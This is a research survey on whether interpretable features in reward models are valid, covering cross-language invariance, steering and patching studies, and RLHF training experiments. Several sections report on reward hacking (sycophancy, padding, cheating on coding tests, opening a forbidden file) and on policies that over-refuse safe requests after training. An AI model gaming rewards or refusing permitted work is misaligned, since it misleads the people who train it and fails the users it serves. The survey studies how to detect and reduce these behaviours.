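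A weaker standard requires only stable rankings. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) measured the cultural values that 20 language models express. The models kept roughly the same order across topics, roles and languages, although their absolute scores moved by more than a fifth of the scale. A stable order is enough to show which model leans further in one direction, but it would not have prevented the gap in pass rates between English and Ukrainian.

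The standard should therefore depend on the use. Choosing between answers to one prompt requires loadings in the same proportions and an intercept that doesn't depend on the response's language or style. If developers want RLHF to apply equal pressure to improve in each of several languages, the loadings must also be the same size. A shared cut-off requires equal intercepts and similar error variances.

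### When "respectful" means different things

All of this assumes that the concept is the same everywhere. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, a 2025 position paper, points out that a failure of invariance can mean either that the test is flawed or that the two groups have different constructs. The statistics can't distinguish between these two explanations.

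"Respectful" is hard to compare across languages. Korean speakers choose among verb endings that mark the relationship between speaker and listener, and a wrong choice can offend. English has no equivalent, so a Korean rater's judgement of respect includes something that an English rater never considers. This is a failure of configural invariance, and adding a constant to the Korean scores would not correct it.

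Developers could restrict the concept to what the communities share, such as not insulting the user or dismissing the question. This allows comparison but leaves out much of what Korean speakers care about, an omission Messick would call construct underrepresentation. Developers could instead keep two separately named features, validate each with local raters, and give up comparing the averages.

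A third possibility is to redefine the concept as the share of local readers who would find a response respectful. The definition is then the same everywhere, and each community applies its own standard. But this measures a somewhat different concept, because two responses could get the same score for quite different reasons, and it does not settle whose judgement counts when local readers disagree. It is probably the most useful of the three options for a chatbot that serves many countries. Researchers should interview raters before using any of them, because without knowing what people mean by the word, they cannot tell whether it was translated badly or the concept itself differs.

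### A formal test for a reward feature

No published study seems to have run a formal invariance test on a reward head, probe or SAE latent, but research on questionnaires offers a template. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) compared English and Chinese versions of a scale that measures how empathetic a piece of technology seems to people. The main index of fit, on which 1 is perfect, was 0.974 when only the pattern of factors had to match, 0.971 when the loadings also had to be equal, and 0.964 when the intercepts did too. Researchers commonly reject a level of invariance if the index drops by more than 0.01 at that step, so the scale passed.

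One could apply this procedure to ArmoRM's 19 heads by treating them as the questions. But the factor model requires independent errors, and the heads' errors would not be independent, because a misunderstood Hindi word could push many of them in the same direction. A plain reward model has only one score. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) develops methods for single questions, but one score alone isn't enough to tell whether the concept or the intercept has changed.

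A better design would set the level of the concept in advance. Researchers could take requests that contain four separate factual questions and write answers that get one, two, three or four of them right. They could then plot the score against the number of correct parts within each language. The slope of the line gives the loading, its height gives the intercept, and the scatter around it gives the error variance. Using both good and bad answers avoids the ambiguity in Zhou's results.

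Half of the material should start in each language, because translated text often reads differently from original text. Bilingual readers should confirm that the answers match in content and sound equally natural. The researcher should also combine each prompt language with each response language, and have the prompt say that the user reads both. Suppose the same answer gets these invented scores:

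| | English answer | Hindi answer |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Hindi prompt | 2.2 | 3.0 |

A study that translated the prompt and answer together would report a gap of 2.0. The table shows that 1.2 of this gap comes from the prompt and cancels when answers to the same prompt are ranked. The other 0.8 comes from the answer's language and would reward a chatbot for switching to Hindi.

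The researcher must decide beforehand how large a difference matters, because a small study can miss a serious difference and a very large study will flag trivial ones. For example, if each correct part adds 0.5 points in English, a slope that differs by 0.05 in another language might be acceptable. If the difference in slopes had a standard deviation of 0.5 across requests, 1,000 requests would give a 90 per cent interval of about ±0.026, which is narrow enough to establish that the slopes are close.

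A straight line suits a reward head or a probe better than an SAE latent, which is inactive on most text. For a latent, the researcher should compare the share of answers that activate it at each level, and its average activation when active. Instead of two languages, the groups could be responses written before and after RLHF, which would test for drift under training.

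## Interventions inside the model: whether the feature drives the reward

A helpfulness feature could pass every editing and translation test and still have no effect on the reward. Text edits test whether the concept affects the feature, a causal link that Borsboom and colleagues require for validity. To test whether the feature affects the reward, researchers keep the text fixed and change the hidden state while the reward model is running.

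### Steering, ablation and patching

Let d be a feature's direction, with length 1, and let f be its activation on a response. Researchers intervene in three main ways:

- **Steering** adds a multiple of the direction. The researcher runs the model up to a chosen layer, replaces h with h + αd, lets the remaining layers run, and compares the new score with the original.
- **Ablation** removes what the feature contributes, replacing h with h − f·d. A milder version sets the activation to its average instead of zero. If the feature is inactive on a response, zero ablation changes nothing.
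- **Activation patching** takes the new value from another response. The researcher runs the model on both, then runs the first again with part of its hidden state copied from the second. To patch only the feature, one replaces h with h + (f₂ − f₁)d.

In each case, the researcher sets the feature's value by hand, so the result can help show whether the feature affects the reward. It is usually little evidence that the feature's label is correct. A researcher can read a steered chat model's answer and judge whether it became more honest, but a reward model returns only a number, and a rise of 0.3 is equally consistent with an honesty feature and a length feature.

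Patching can test both claims if the two responses differ only in honesty. The score then changes only if the difference in honesty changes the feature and the feature affects the reward. Ordinary preference pairs don't allow this, because the chosen and rejected responses differ in many ways.

At the reward head's input, the effect of each intervention follows from the formula r = w·h + b. Steering changes the score by α(w·d), ablation by −f(w·d), and patching by (f₂ − f₁)(w·d). Only interventions at earlier layers can have effects that can't be calculated from this formula alone, because later layers may amplify, cancel or reverse the change.

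### Attribution and patching in two reward models

Nadaf published the main study of interventions on existing reward models with the reward-lens library. It covers Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, which each have 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both parts add their output to the hidden state, so the final hidden state is the sum of 64 outputs and the initial embedding. Nadaf multiplies each output by w to divide the reward among the components, and calls this attribution.

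Attribution describes where the score's terms come from. Patching asks what would happen if a component had produced something else. Nadaf ran the model on a preferred answer, replaced one component's output with its output on the rejected answer, and repeated this for all 64. If attribution identified the important components, the two rankings should agree. The rank correlations were:

| Preference pair | Skywork-Reward | ArmoRM |
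|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.45 | −0.28 |
| Correctness | −0.26 | 0.13 |
| Safety | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| Mean | −0.26 | −0.03 |

Each correlation comes from a single preference pair, probably because patching every component took about 30 minutes per pair. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last MLP had the largest attribution, at 5.60 points, but patching the late MLPs had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP changed the score by 30.31 points.

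Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy, with parallel paths compensating when a late MLP changes. This can't be right for the last MLP, because only a normalisation step and the head come after it. Another possible explanation is that the library copies activations position by position and stops when the shorter text ends. If the preferred answer is longer, the patch never reaches its final token, which is the only one the head uses. Nothing after the last MLP moves information between tokens, so patching that MLP would then have exactly zero effect, however much it contributes to the score.

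The large early effects are also hard to interpret. Swapping one answer for the other changes the score only by the difference between their scores, which averaged 6.4 points on Skywork's helpfulness pairs. An effect of 30 points from one component suggests the patch scrambled the input, since it gave each word of one answer the early activations of the word at the same position in the other.

So the negative correlations are weak evidence about how reward models work. Nadaf's practical advice on the reward-lens package page is still sound. He advises users to explore with attribution and then check important claims by patching. Users would do well to choose pairs of equal length whose words line up.

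### Why the dose-response lines were straight

Nadaf also steered along six concept directions. For each concept, the library takes pairs of examples with more and less of it, averages the differences between their hidden states, and rescales the result to length 1. Nadaf added between −2 and 2 times each direction and recorded the score. In Skywork, the points fell on almost perfectly straight lines:

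| Concept | Cosine with w | Slope | Slope ÷ cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

Nadaf reads the straight lines as a strong sign that the model represents these concepts as linear directions. But the library's default is to extract and add the directions at the final layer. If v is the concept's direction, then

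w·(h + αv) + b = (w·h + b) + α|w| cos(v, w)

which is a straight line in α for any v, including one from a random-number generator. The slope is the cosine times |w|, so dividing slope by cosine should give the same number for every concept. It does, to within about 5 per cent. The small differences could come from rounding and from the normalisation step before the head, which divides the hidden state by its overall size. Adding a vector of length 2 to a much longer hidden state barely changes that size.

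The slopes therefore give almost no information beyond the cosines. Steering at a layer such as 16 would actually test whether the feature drives the reward, especially with random directions of the same length for comparison.

ArmoRM's slopes were about a hundredth as large as Skywork's, with a maximum of 0.0079 for helpfulness. Most of this difference comes from the units. On helpfulness pairs, ArmoRM's scores for preferred and rejected answers differed by 0.08 on average, compared with 6.4 for Skywork. One step along the helpfulness direction changed the score by 10 per cent of that gap in ArmoRM and 13 per cent in Skywork. The cosines, which don't depend on units, were also lower in ArmoRM, at 0.08 or less. However, ArmoRM's cosines rely on the averaged direction, which only approximates how it scores any given prompt.

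A bigger concern is whether the directions match their names. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, so we would expect their directions' cosines with w to have opposite signs, but both directions point towards higher reward in both models. Perhaps the examples with more confidence and those with more hedging were both better written than their counterparts, in which case each direction would partly measure writing quality.

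In Skywork, four further directions, for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, had pairwise cosines of 0.53 to 0.92. Nadaf's method learns each direction by averaging the differences between preferred and rejected answers, so whatever makes answers preferable in general will appear in all of them. If these directions were as loosely aligned with the reward direction w as the six concepts, that alignment alone would not explain the overlap, because two directions that each have a cosine of 0.3 with w, and share nothing else, have a cosine of 0.09 with each other.

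### Turning up a safety latent

Zhang and colleagues built a reward model, SARM, around an SAE. Each latent adds its activation fᵢ times a weight wᵢ to the reward. To show that they could control the model, they picked the latent whose activation differed most between chosen and rejected responses to safety prompts. They then multiplied its weight by a constant and scored the responses in a different benchmark. Rewards rose clearly for the chosen responses to safety prompts and hardly changed for everything else.

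Multiplying wᵢ by c changes the reward by (c − 1)wᵢfᵢ, so it was certain before the experiment that the latent drives the reward. The experiment tested where the latent is active, which is evidence about the link from text to feature. The result is encouraging because the researchers chose the latent on one benchmark and tested it on another. But the comparison group mixed rejected responses to safety prompts with all the responses to other prompts. A rise in reward for the unsafe responses is the failure that would matter most, and it could easily disappear in a group that large. A better test would compare the preferred and rejected responses to safety prompts directly.

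Expressing the reward as an exact sum of feature contributions doesn't guarantee that the features are interpretable. Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, and the reward was still an exact sum of contributions. The model's benchmark score fell from 73.6 to 68.4 but remained above ArmoRM's 66.5.

For reward models without a built-in SAE, *IR³* (2026) adds a term to the SAE's training loss that penalises errors along the reward direction. This reduces the part of the score lost to reconstruction error and so makes the breakdown more complete, but it does not check the labels.

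### Poisoning the data instead of the model

*SAFER* takes a less direct route, using latents to decide which training data to change. The researchers trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs, most of them concerned with safety, and then an SAE with 16,384 latents on the hidden states. They gave each latent the score

sᵢ = (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻) / (aᵢ⁺ + aᵢ⁻ + C)

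where aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are its total activations on chosen and rejected responses, and C is a constant that keeps rarely active latents from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o read passages that activated the top-ranked latents and rated their relevance to safety from 1 to 5. The 32 latents with a rating of 5 became the safety features. On a random sample of 500 latents, human ratings matched GPT-4o's exactly more than 80 per cent of the time and never differed by more than two points.

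The researchers then used the 32 latents to find the pairs in which the chosen response looked much safer than the rejected one. They reversed the labels of those pairs and trained new reward models. With 5 per cent of labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy was:

| How the pairs were chosen | Safety accuracy | Chat accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
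| By difference in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By safety latents | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Reversing the pairs selected using the latents reduced safety performance but not chat performance. Removing the 4 per cent of pairs with the lowest safety scores had a smaller effect, raising safety accuracy from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one.

These results are good evidence that the latents, as a group, respond to safety in text. They aren't evidence that the latents drove the original model's reward, because nobody changed a latent inside that model. Reversing labels on safety pairs would teach a new model bad safety judgements even if none of the 32 latents had affected the original model's reward. A safety classifier that doesn't use a reward model's internals might find the same pairs, and it would have made a useful baseline.

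### Latents that predict and latents that matter

*SAFER* and SARM both look for latents that are more active on one kind of response than another. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that scores based on such differences do not, in general, determine what an intervention would do. Natural text only shows how the output varies along the directions in which hidden states naturally vary, but an edit can move the state in other directions.

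In their simplest example, two entries of the hidden state are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A regression on the first entry alone predicts that adding 1 to it will raise the output by 1, but the output doesn't change. A reward model could have the same structure if accuracy and courtesy always occurred together in the data. A courtesy latent would then predict the reward perfectly, even though steering it would not change the reward.

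With the model's weights, one can do better. If F(h) is the output and Δ is the planned change to the hidden state, the first-order estimate of the effect is

Δ · ∇F(h)

where ∇F(h) is the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes with each entry of h. Computing it takes one backward pass through the model per prompt. For a reward model, F is the score, and at the head's input the gradient is simply w.

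Guo and colleagues compared predictions from the gradient and from a linear probe on four ordinary language models, using the log-probability of the right answer as the output. For ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction correctly 91 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and the probe did so 17 to 35 per cent of the time. The probe's scores are below the 50 per cent expected from guessing because the researchers counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probe read only the final token, so it could not predict any change for the many latents that were active only on earlier tokens.

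In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that a discovery method ranked first hardly changed this probability, while ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing the main results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common the problem is.

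Gradients can also estimate an intervention's effect poorly. When they steered by five times a latent's maximum activation, the actual effect per unit differed from the gradient estimate by more than 50% for most latents. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared a similar approximation with actual patching in models that control robots, and found a correlation of only 0.09 in one of them. Researchers can use gradients to choose which of thousands of latents to test, but they still need to run the intervention on the ones they intend to report.

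### Driving the reward under the wrong name

Suppose three latents at the input to a reward model's head have been labelled "honesty". A researcher edits responses to change only honesty, then only length, and multiplies each latent's change in activation by w·d. The numbers are invented.

| Latent | Change from honesty edit | Change from length edit | w·d | Reward via honesty | Reward via length |
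|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Steering can't distinguish A from B, which is a length feature, and text edits can't distinguish A from C, which doesn't affect the reward, so both tests are needed to identify A. Latent C could still be useful for monitoring because it tracks honesty as closely as A does, but it can't explain why a response scored well.

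SARM may contain an example of B. GPT-4o labelled one of its latents "Ethical considerations", and the latent's weight is positive and nearly as large as the one for "Calculations and programming". One of the three passages the paper gives to support the label is a polite closing line that invites further questions. If such lines reliably activate the latent, a chatbot could raise its reward by ending every answer with one, and a developer reading the breakdown would see the increase attributed to ethical considerations.

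Skywork's agreement direction may also be misnamed. It had the highest slope of the six, but when Nadaf scored answers that flattered a user by agreeing with a false claim, Skywork strongly preferred honest corrections. Nadaf suggests that the model rewards agreement on substance and penalises flattery. That could be right, although the flattery test used only two pairs of answers. If so, "agreement" is too broad a name. The name matters because removing a misnamed direction could also remove something developers wanted to keep. Nadaf proposes removing the agreement direction from the reward head, and Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, in *One Bias After Another*, have tried correcting reward-model biases after training.

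Showing that a reward model doesn't use a feature is harder than showing that it does. A zero value of w·d rules out an effect only for a direction at the head's input, since later layers can turn an earlier direction into one that the head rewards. Ablation can also miss a feature's role if other latents carry the same information. Mueller and colleagues found that capturing a concept took about ten latents, so the model may still use the concept through the other nine after one is removed. Researchers should ablate the whole group before concluding that the model doesn't use the concept.

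### Activations that no text would produce

A well-known weakness of steering is that the altered hidden state may be unlike any the model produces when it reads text, in which case the model's response may not show how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found such departures with three common methods, including steering-like edits and SAE reconstructions.

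They also built a small network to show the harm. One of its units computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs zero unless the result is positive. To turn class B into class A, a researcher adds the average difference between the two classes, which changes one class-B state from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now outputs 0.5, and the network switches its answer to A. This switch depends entirely on a unit that no natural input activates, even though the intervention appears to have found the direction that separates the classes.

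Large steps make this more likely. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered two language models towards tasks such as translating into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference between a prompt that demonstrated the task and one that didn't. Vectors of natural length had almost no effect.

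Some versions of the objection go too far by requiring steered states to match natural ones exactly. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that a steered state almost surely matches no state that any prompt produces, but a steered state can differ slightly from every natural one and still have the same effect on the score. Grant and colleagues themselves regard departures from natural states as harmless for many purposes when they don't affect later layers.

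Steering at the reward head's input can't activate silent units in later layers, because only the linear head follows. That same linearity makes steering there uninformative. When steering is applied at earlier layers, the model may partly correct the change. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) presents evidence that later layers pull disturbed states back towards natural ones, and suggests that steering works by pushing a state far enough that it settles somewhere else. If so, a small steering step could show no effect even for a feature that drives the reward.

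One remedy is to keep the altered states realistic. Grant and colleagues added a training penalty that pulls patched states towards natural states with the intended properties. Small penalties brought the patched states closer to natural ones without making the intervention less accurate. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) steers along the curved surface on which natural activations lie, which produces outputs closer to natural outputs than steering in a straight line.

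Nadaf's library includes a check for unrealistic patches, but its default threshold looks much too strict. The check measures how far an activation lies from the average, adjusted for the natural spread in each direction, and flags distances above 2. For normally distributed activations with 4,096 entries, the typical distance is about √4096 = 64, so the check would flag practically every natural activation unless the code rescales the distance. Comparing patched activations with those from held-out real answers would avoid the problem.

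A large effect can also be a warning sign. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) recommend comparing any patch with a patch of the whole state at the same place. In one language model, a method trained to find the most effective direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire final state did. One part of the state can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. For instance, if two answers' scores differ by 1 point, one direction might contribute +3 and everything else −2. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the method to match the natural effect instead of rewarding larger ones, so a bigger effect isn't better evidence that a direction carries the concept.

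Shih and colleagues also found a case in which a model clearly used an edited state as intended. They trained language models to keep a running record of a puzzle's state, then changed the internal representation of one recorded state without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the edited state 80 per cent of the time in one version of the puzzle and 91 per cent in another, compared with about 2 per cent after random edits. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match, which would not have happened if the edit had merely pushed the model towards one answer.

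Steering could use the same idea to provide some evidence about whether a reward feature's label is right. A good reward model should reward refusal after a dangerous request and penalise it after a harmless one. If a latent is correctly labelled "the response refuses" and the model uses it that way, steering it at a middle layer should raise the score in the first case and lower it in the second. A latent that stands for polite or cautious wording would probably move both scores in the same direction. The steering steps should be no larger than the difference between real refusals and real answers. The experiment would not work at Skywork's final layer, where adding a fixed vector changes the score by almost the same amount for every prompt.

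## Training experiments: whether a feature keeps its meaning under optimisation

All the tests so far measure the feature on text that somebody had already written or edited. In RLHF, a language model, usually called the policy, learns to write whatever scores highest. Few psychological scales are used under similar conditions. Someone filling in an anxiety questionnaire, for example, doesn't get thousands of attempts and a score after each one.

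School exams are the closest analogy to training on a reward feature. If a maths exam has the same ten types of question every year, teachers can drill pupils on those ten, and marks will rise faster than mathematical knowledge. The exam may still measure knowledge well for pupils who haven't been coached. Messick holds that validation should cover how a score is used, so a feature that measures helpfulness well in existing answers still needs evidence that it works as a training target.

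### How a good feature goes wrong

Suppose helpfulness H and length L each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.8 in the validation data, and a feature computes f = H + L. Its correlation with helpfulness is

(1 + 0.8) / √(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8) = 0.95

which would satisfy most researchers. But the 0.8 may arise only because the data contain answers from many language models, and the better models write answers that are both longer and more helpful. One model's answers to a single prompt could look quite different. Suppose their length still has a standard deviation of 1, while their helpfulness has a standard deviation of only 0.3 and no correlation with length.

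As before, the ideal result of RLHF weights each answer by exp(f/β). For normally distributed attributes, this leads to a simple formula that Lamparth, Fein and colleagues derive in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). Training changes the attributes' averages by

Cv / β

where C is the table of variances and covariances in the original model's answers, and v lists the feature's weights on the attributes. With β = 0.5, length rises by 1 / 0.5 = 2 and helpfulness by 0.09 / 0.5 = 0.18. The feature therefore rises by 2.18. In the validation data, a rise of that size went with a rise in helpfulness of about 1.09.

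The feature gives helpfulness and length the same weight, but length rises 11 times as much because the original model already writes many long answers, and making them more common takes only a small departure from it. The feature's formula stays the same, but its correlation with helpfulness is only 0.29 among this policy's own answers. Training has also raised the intercept, in the sense used for comparing languages, so an equally helpful answer now scores about 2 points more.

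### Penalising length

An obvious remedy is to penalise length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues tried this with an actual reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, using it to train 3-billion-parameter Llama policies. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens and trained four policies at each value of λ.

| | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
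| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average confidence the policy states | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the policy got many more trivia questions wrong while expressing slightly more confidence. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that the correction moves the optimisation pressure from length to another attribute that the reward model favours. They suggest, plausibly, that a length penalty discourages hedging, because language models give longer answers when they hedge out of uncertainty, and that reward models tend to prefer confident answers anyway.

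The penalty probably caused the loss of accuracy, because policies trained without it kept the original model's accuracy of 0.56. The evidence that optimisation pressure shifted to confidence is weaker. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15, so most of the overconfidence comes from additional wrong answers. The researchers did not test whether the reward model's tendency to score confident answers higher caused the change. The 95 per cent interval for trivia accuracy at λ = 8 is also wide, from 0.29 to 0.52.

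Length is the only bias they corrected in a training run, and in other models optimisation may exploit a different flaw instead. They cite Miao and colleagues, who applied the same kind of penalty to three other policies and found over-cautious refusals late in training, but did not measure how often the unpenalised policies refused.

### Four outcomes with the same benchmark results

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tests include every answer's true quality. In their example, the reward is length + confidence + quality, and the correction removes length. By the formula above, average confidence then changes by −cov(length, confidence)/β, and average quality by −cov(length, quality)/β. Both covariances come from the original policy's answers, so the benchmark's answers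 need not reveal them. With variances of 1 and β = 1, four policies could give these results:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

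"Bias substitution" is a misleading label for the third row, where confidence falls, because the correction reduced two biases and still made the answers worse. The formal definition counts any change in another biased attribute as substitution, whether that attribute rises or falls. A length penalty can raise confidence, as it did in the training experiment, only if longer answers are less confident.

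The theorem proves that such cases exist but does not show that they are common. Benchmark scores do partly predict training results. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. The models' RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.61 with how well reinforcement learning turned out. That correlation is useful for choosing among reward models but too low to certify one.

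Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without overcorrecting it or substituting another. Twelve found that the trained policy's answers improved, but they did not track other biases, so they could not rule out substitution.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

Another approach is to edit the reward model itself. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein and colleagues tested five reward models for several biases and tried to remove each bias from the final hidden state. For length, they paired correct maths answers averaging 171 words with padded versions averaging 477. The difference between the two sets' average hidden states, rescaled to length 1, gave a direction p. They then ablated it, replacing h with

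h − (p·h)p

For a linear reward head, this is equivalent to changing the weights from w to w − (w·p)p, which is a small edit to the head.

An older reward model favoured padded answers. The developers of several newer models had selected training data to avoid this, but those models had the opposite bias and too often preferred a wrong answer to a correct but wordy one. Removing the direction reduced both biases without lowering accuracy on the concise answers.

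The method also worked for hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers had cut the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent. After the edit, the models preferred direct answers on questions where they ranked the options correctly, and hedged answers on questions where they ranked them incorrectly. Fein and colleagues had similar success with a bias towards answers in certain positions, and accuracy on a general benchmark did not fall significantly.

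The method worked poorly on two biases: sycophancy, and a preference for or against the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues attribute this to complex features that depend on context. Sycophancy, for example, depends on context because agreeing with the user is a fault only when the user is wrong. If p represents agreement, removing it also removes the reward for agreeing with users who are right. A single direction could do better only if the hidden state already combined the fact that the response agrees with the fact that the user is wrong.

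Lamparth and Fein, who worked on both papers, later compared this method with one by Huang and colleagues, which fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it from the scores. Each of the five reward models chose the best of 64 answers to each prompt. Across all prompts, subtracting the curve reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and the correlation was then negative in four of the five models. In one model, the correlation went from 0.09 to −0.23.

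The two correlations can differ because the pooled one also reflects differences between prompts, including the prompt-only term c(x). Removing the direction moved the within-prompt correlation towards zero in all five models. A judge model preferred the edited model's choices to the unedited model's 51.5 to 54.4 per cent of the time for four reward models, and 46.2 per cent for the fifth. The researchers did not measure whether the chosen answers had become more confident or sycophantic, so by their own standard they can't confirm that even the four improvements were successes.

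### Whether sycophancy and length are separate

Correcting one bias at a time assumes that the biases are separate inside the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence against this. They describe exploits of sycophancy and length as occupying "nearly identical regions" of a reward model's representation space. If they are right, this is a serious failure of discriminant validity, because nobody could justify naming a feature in that region "sycophancy" rather than "length".

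In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, the Hacker, to get high scores by exploiting a fixed reward model. A small neural network, the Auditor, learned to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from good answers using the reward model's hidden states. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5, the Auditor scored 0.82 on sycophancy and 0.79 on length when they trained it on the same type of exploit. When they trained it on one and tested it on the other, it still scored 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from cheating on coding tests was much weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62.

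An Auditor trained on sycophancy lacks discriminant validity as a sycophancy detector, since it would flag many answers that are only padded. The two exploits may still occupy different regions of the hidden state. Suppose that, in two of its dimensions, good answers lie near (0, 0), sycophantic ones near (2, 1) and padded ones near (2, −1). A detector trained on either exploit would catch both, even though the second coordinate separates the two exploits. The transfer could also come from the Hacker's writing style, because the Hacker generated the exploits while the good answers came from a preference dataset. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to tell sycophantic exploits from padded ones.

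The strength of detection transfer between exploits also poorly predicts whether training a model on one will increase another. Training the Hacker to cheat on coding tests raised its sycophancy rate from 36 to 59 per cent, although coding exploits were the least similar to the others in the Auditor's results.

Among ordinary chatbot answers, sycophantic ones can be shorter rather than longer. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A feature that treats padding as sycophancy would miss some of these shorter sycophantic responses.

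### Probes as part of the reward

Beigi and colleagues then used the Auditor in training. They multiplied the reward by A^γ, where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that an answer is genuine and γ sets how strongly the reward is reduced. This requires positive rewards, because shrinking a negative one would raise it. Ordinary RLHF raised a Llama 3.1 policy's sycophancy from 34 to 68 per cent, while RLHF with the Auditor ended at 36 per cent with almost the same gain in helpfulness.

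Other researchers have used probes on ordinary language models as the reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) wanted Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, to label claims and attempted corrections, and trained probes to predict those labels from Gemma's hidden states. They then used reinforcement learning to reward Gemma for retractions and corrections that the probes scored highly. Using the probes cost about a ninetieth as much as asking Gemini.

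The full system produced 58 per cent fewer false claims. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims. The rest came from corrections the system made while the model was in use, choosing the best of 32 attempts each time. With the same monitoring and corrections, the untrained model made roughly 31 per cent fewer false claims. The probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so training could not alter the hidden states used to compute the reward.

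Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tested how much this precaution matters. Training can lower a probe's score by changing what the model writes, or by changing the hidden states produced by the same text. In one experiment, a language model solved number puzzles and could cheat by opening a forbidden file. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it cheated every time within ten updates. Subtracting a probe's score for forbidden actions from the reward nearly eliminated cheating, and honest solutions rose to at least 96 per cent.

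This training reduced the original probe's accuracy on held-out examples from 98 to 57 per cent when the training algorithm could adjust the hidden states directly through the probe, but only to between 87 and 90 per cent when it could not. A newly fitted linear probe reached 97 to 98 per cent accuracy in every case, so the model still represented the concept.

In another experiment, the entire reward came from a direction for harmful content in a frozen copy of the model. The harmfulness score of Mistral 7B's answers to a set of harmful requests fell from 0.70 to 0.01, but the model also refused 20 per cent of safe requests, up from 2 per cent before training. With longer training, answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which still scored as harmless.

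The direction scored the refusals correctly, since they did no harm, but the reward covered too little of what developers want from an answer. Checking whether the original probe still worked would not have revealed this, because the check used held-out answers that the policy had not written.

Fel and colleagues also had some success with sycophancy, which Fein and colleagues could not remove from finished reward models. They trained a policy with direct preference optimisation, which uses preference pairs without a separate reward model, and penalised it for relying on a sycophancy direction when preferring one answer to another. Sycophancy stayed near its earlier level while the policy's other abilities improved as usual. Filtering the data had hardly helped, because fewer than 1 per cent of examples looked sycophantic.

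### What revalidation costs

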